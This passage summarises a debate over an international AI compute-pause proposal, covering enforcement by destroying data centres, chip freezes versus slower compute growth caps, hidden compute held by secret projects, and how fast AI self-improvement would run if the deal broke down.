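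Davidson doubts that they would carry this out. A country that caught its rival cheating would have to give up, within days, its own data centres and the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then would be most of its economy. Destruction would also hurt China more than the United States. In 2040 China has 20 per cent of the world's computing and the United States has 35 per cent, but China has only 8 per cent of the computing that countries keep in safe storage, while the United States has 80 per cent. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by thezvi, questions whether the data centres would get built at all, because he can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. thezvi thinks this is one of the easier problems if the economics work.

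The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* questions Davidson's premise that speed is the main source of risk. If researchers learn during the pause how to make AI safe, a faster race afterward could be less dangerous than a slower one today.

Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments could permit more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. The drawback is that new algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to secret projects. Davidson also accepts that AI may be easier to keep safe when it improves through larger models instead of new methods, and isn't sure which approach is better.

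A lower growth cap would be a compromise between the two. If the world's computing grew by 26 per cent a year from 2030, the slowest rate in the supplement, it would rise tenfold by 2040 instead of ten-thousandfold. By the proposal's estimate, a breakdown would then make self-improvement about five times as fast, instead of 600 times. But secret projects would have a larger share of the world's computing. The 1.4 million hidden H100-equivalents would make up about 0.05 per cent of it in 2040, roughly 20 times their share in 2034 under Plan A. Permits would also be scarcer, and a slower-growing economy would have less money for the dividend meant to keep voters in favour of the deal.
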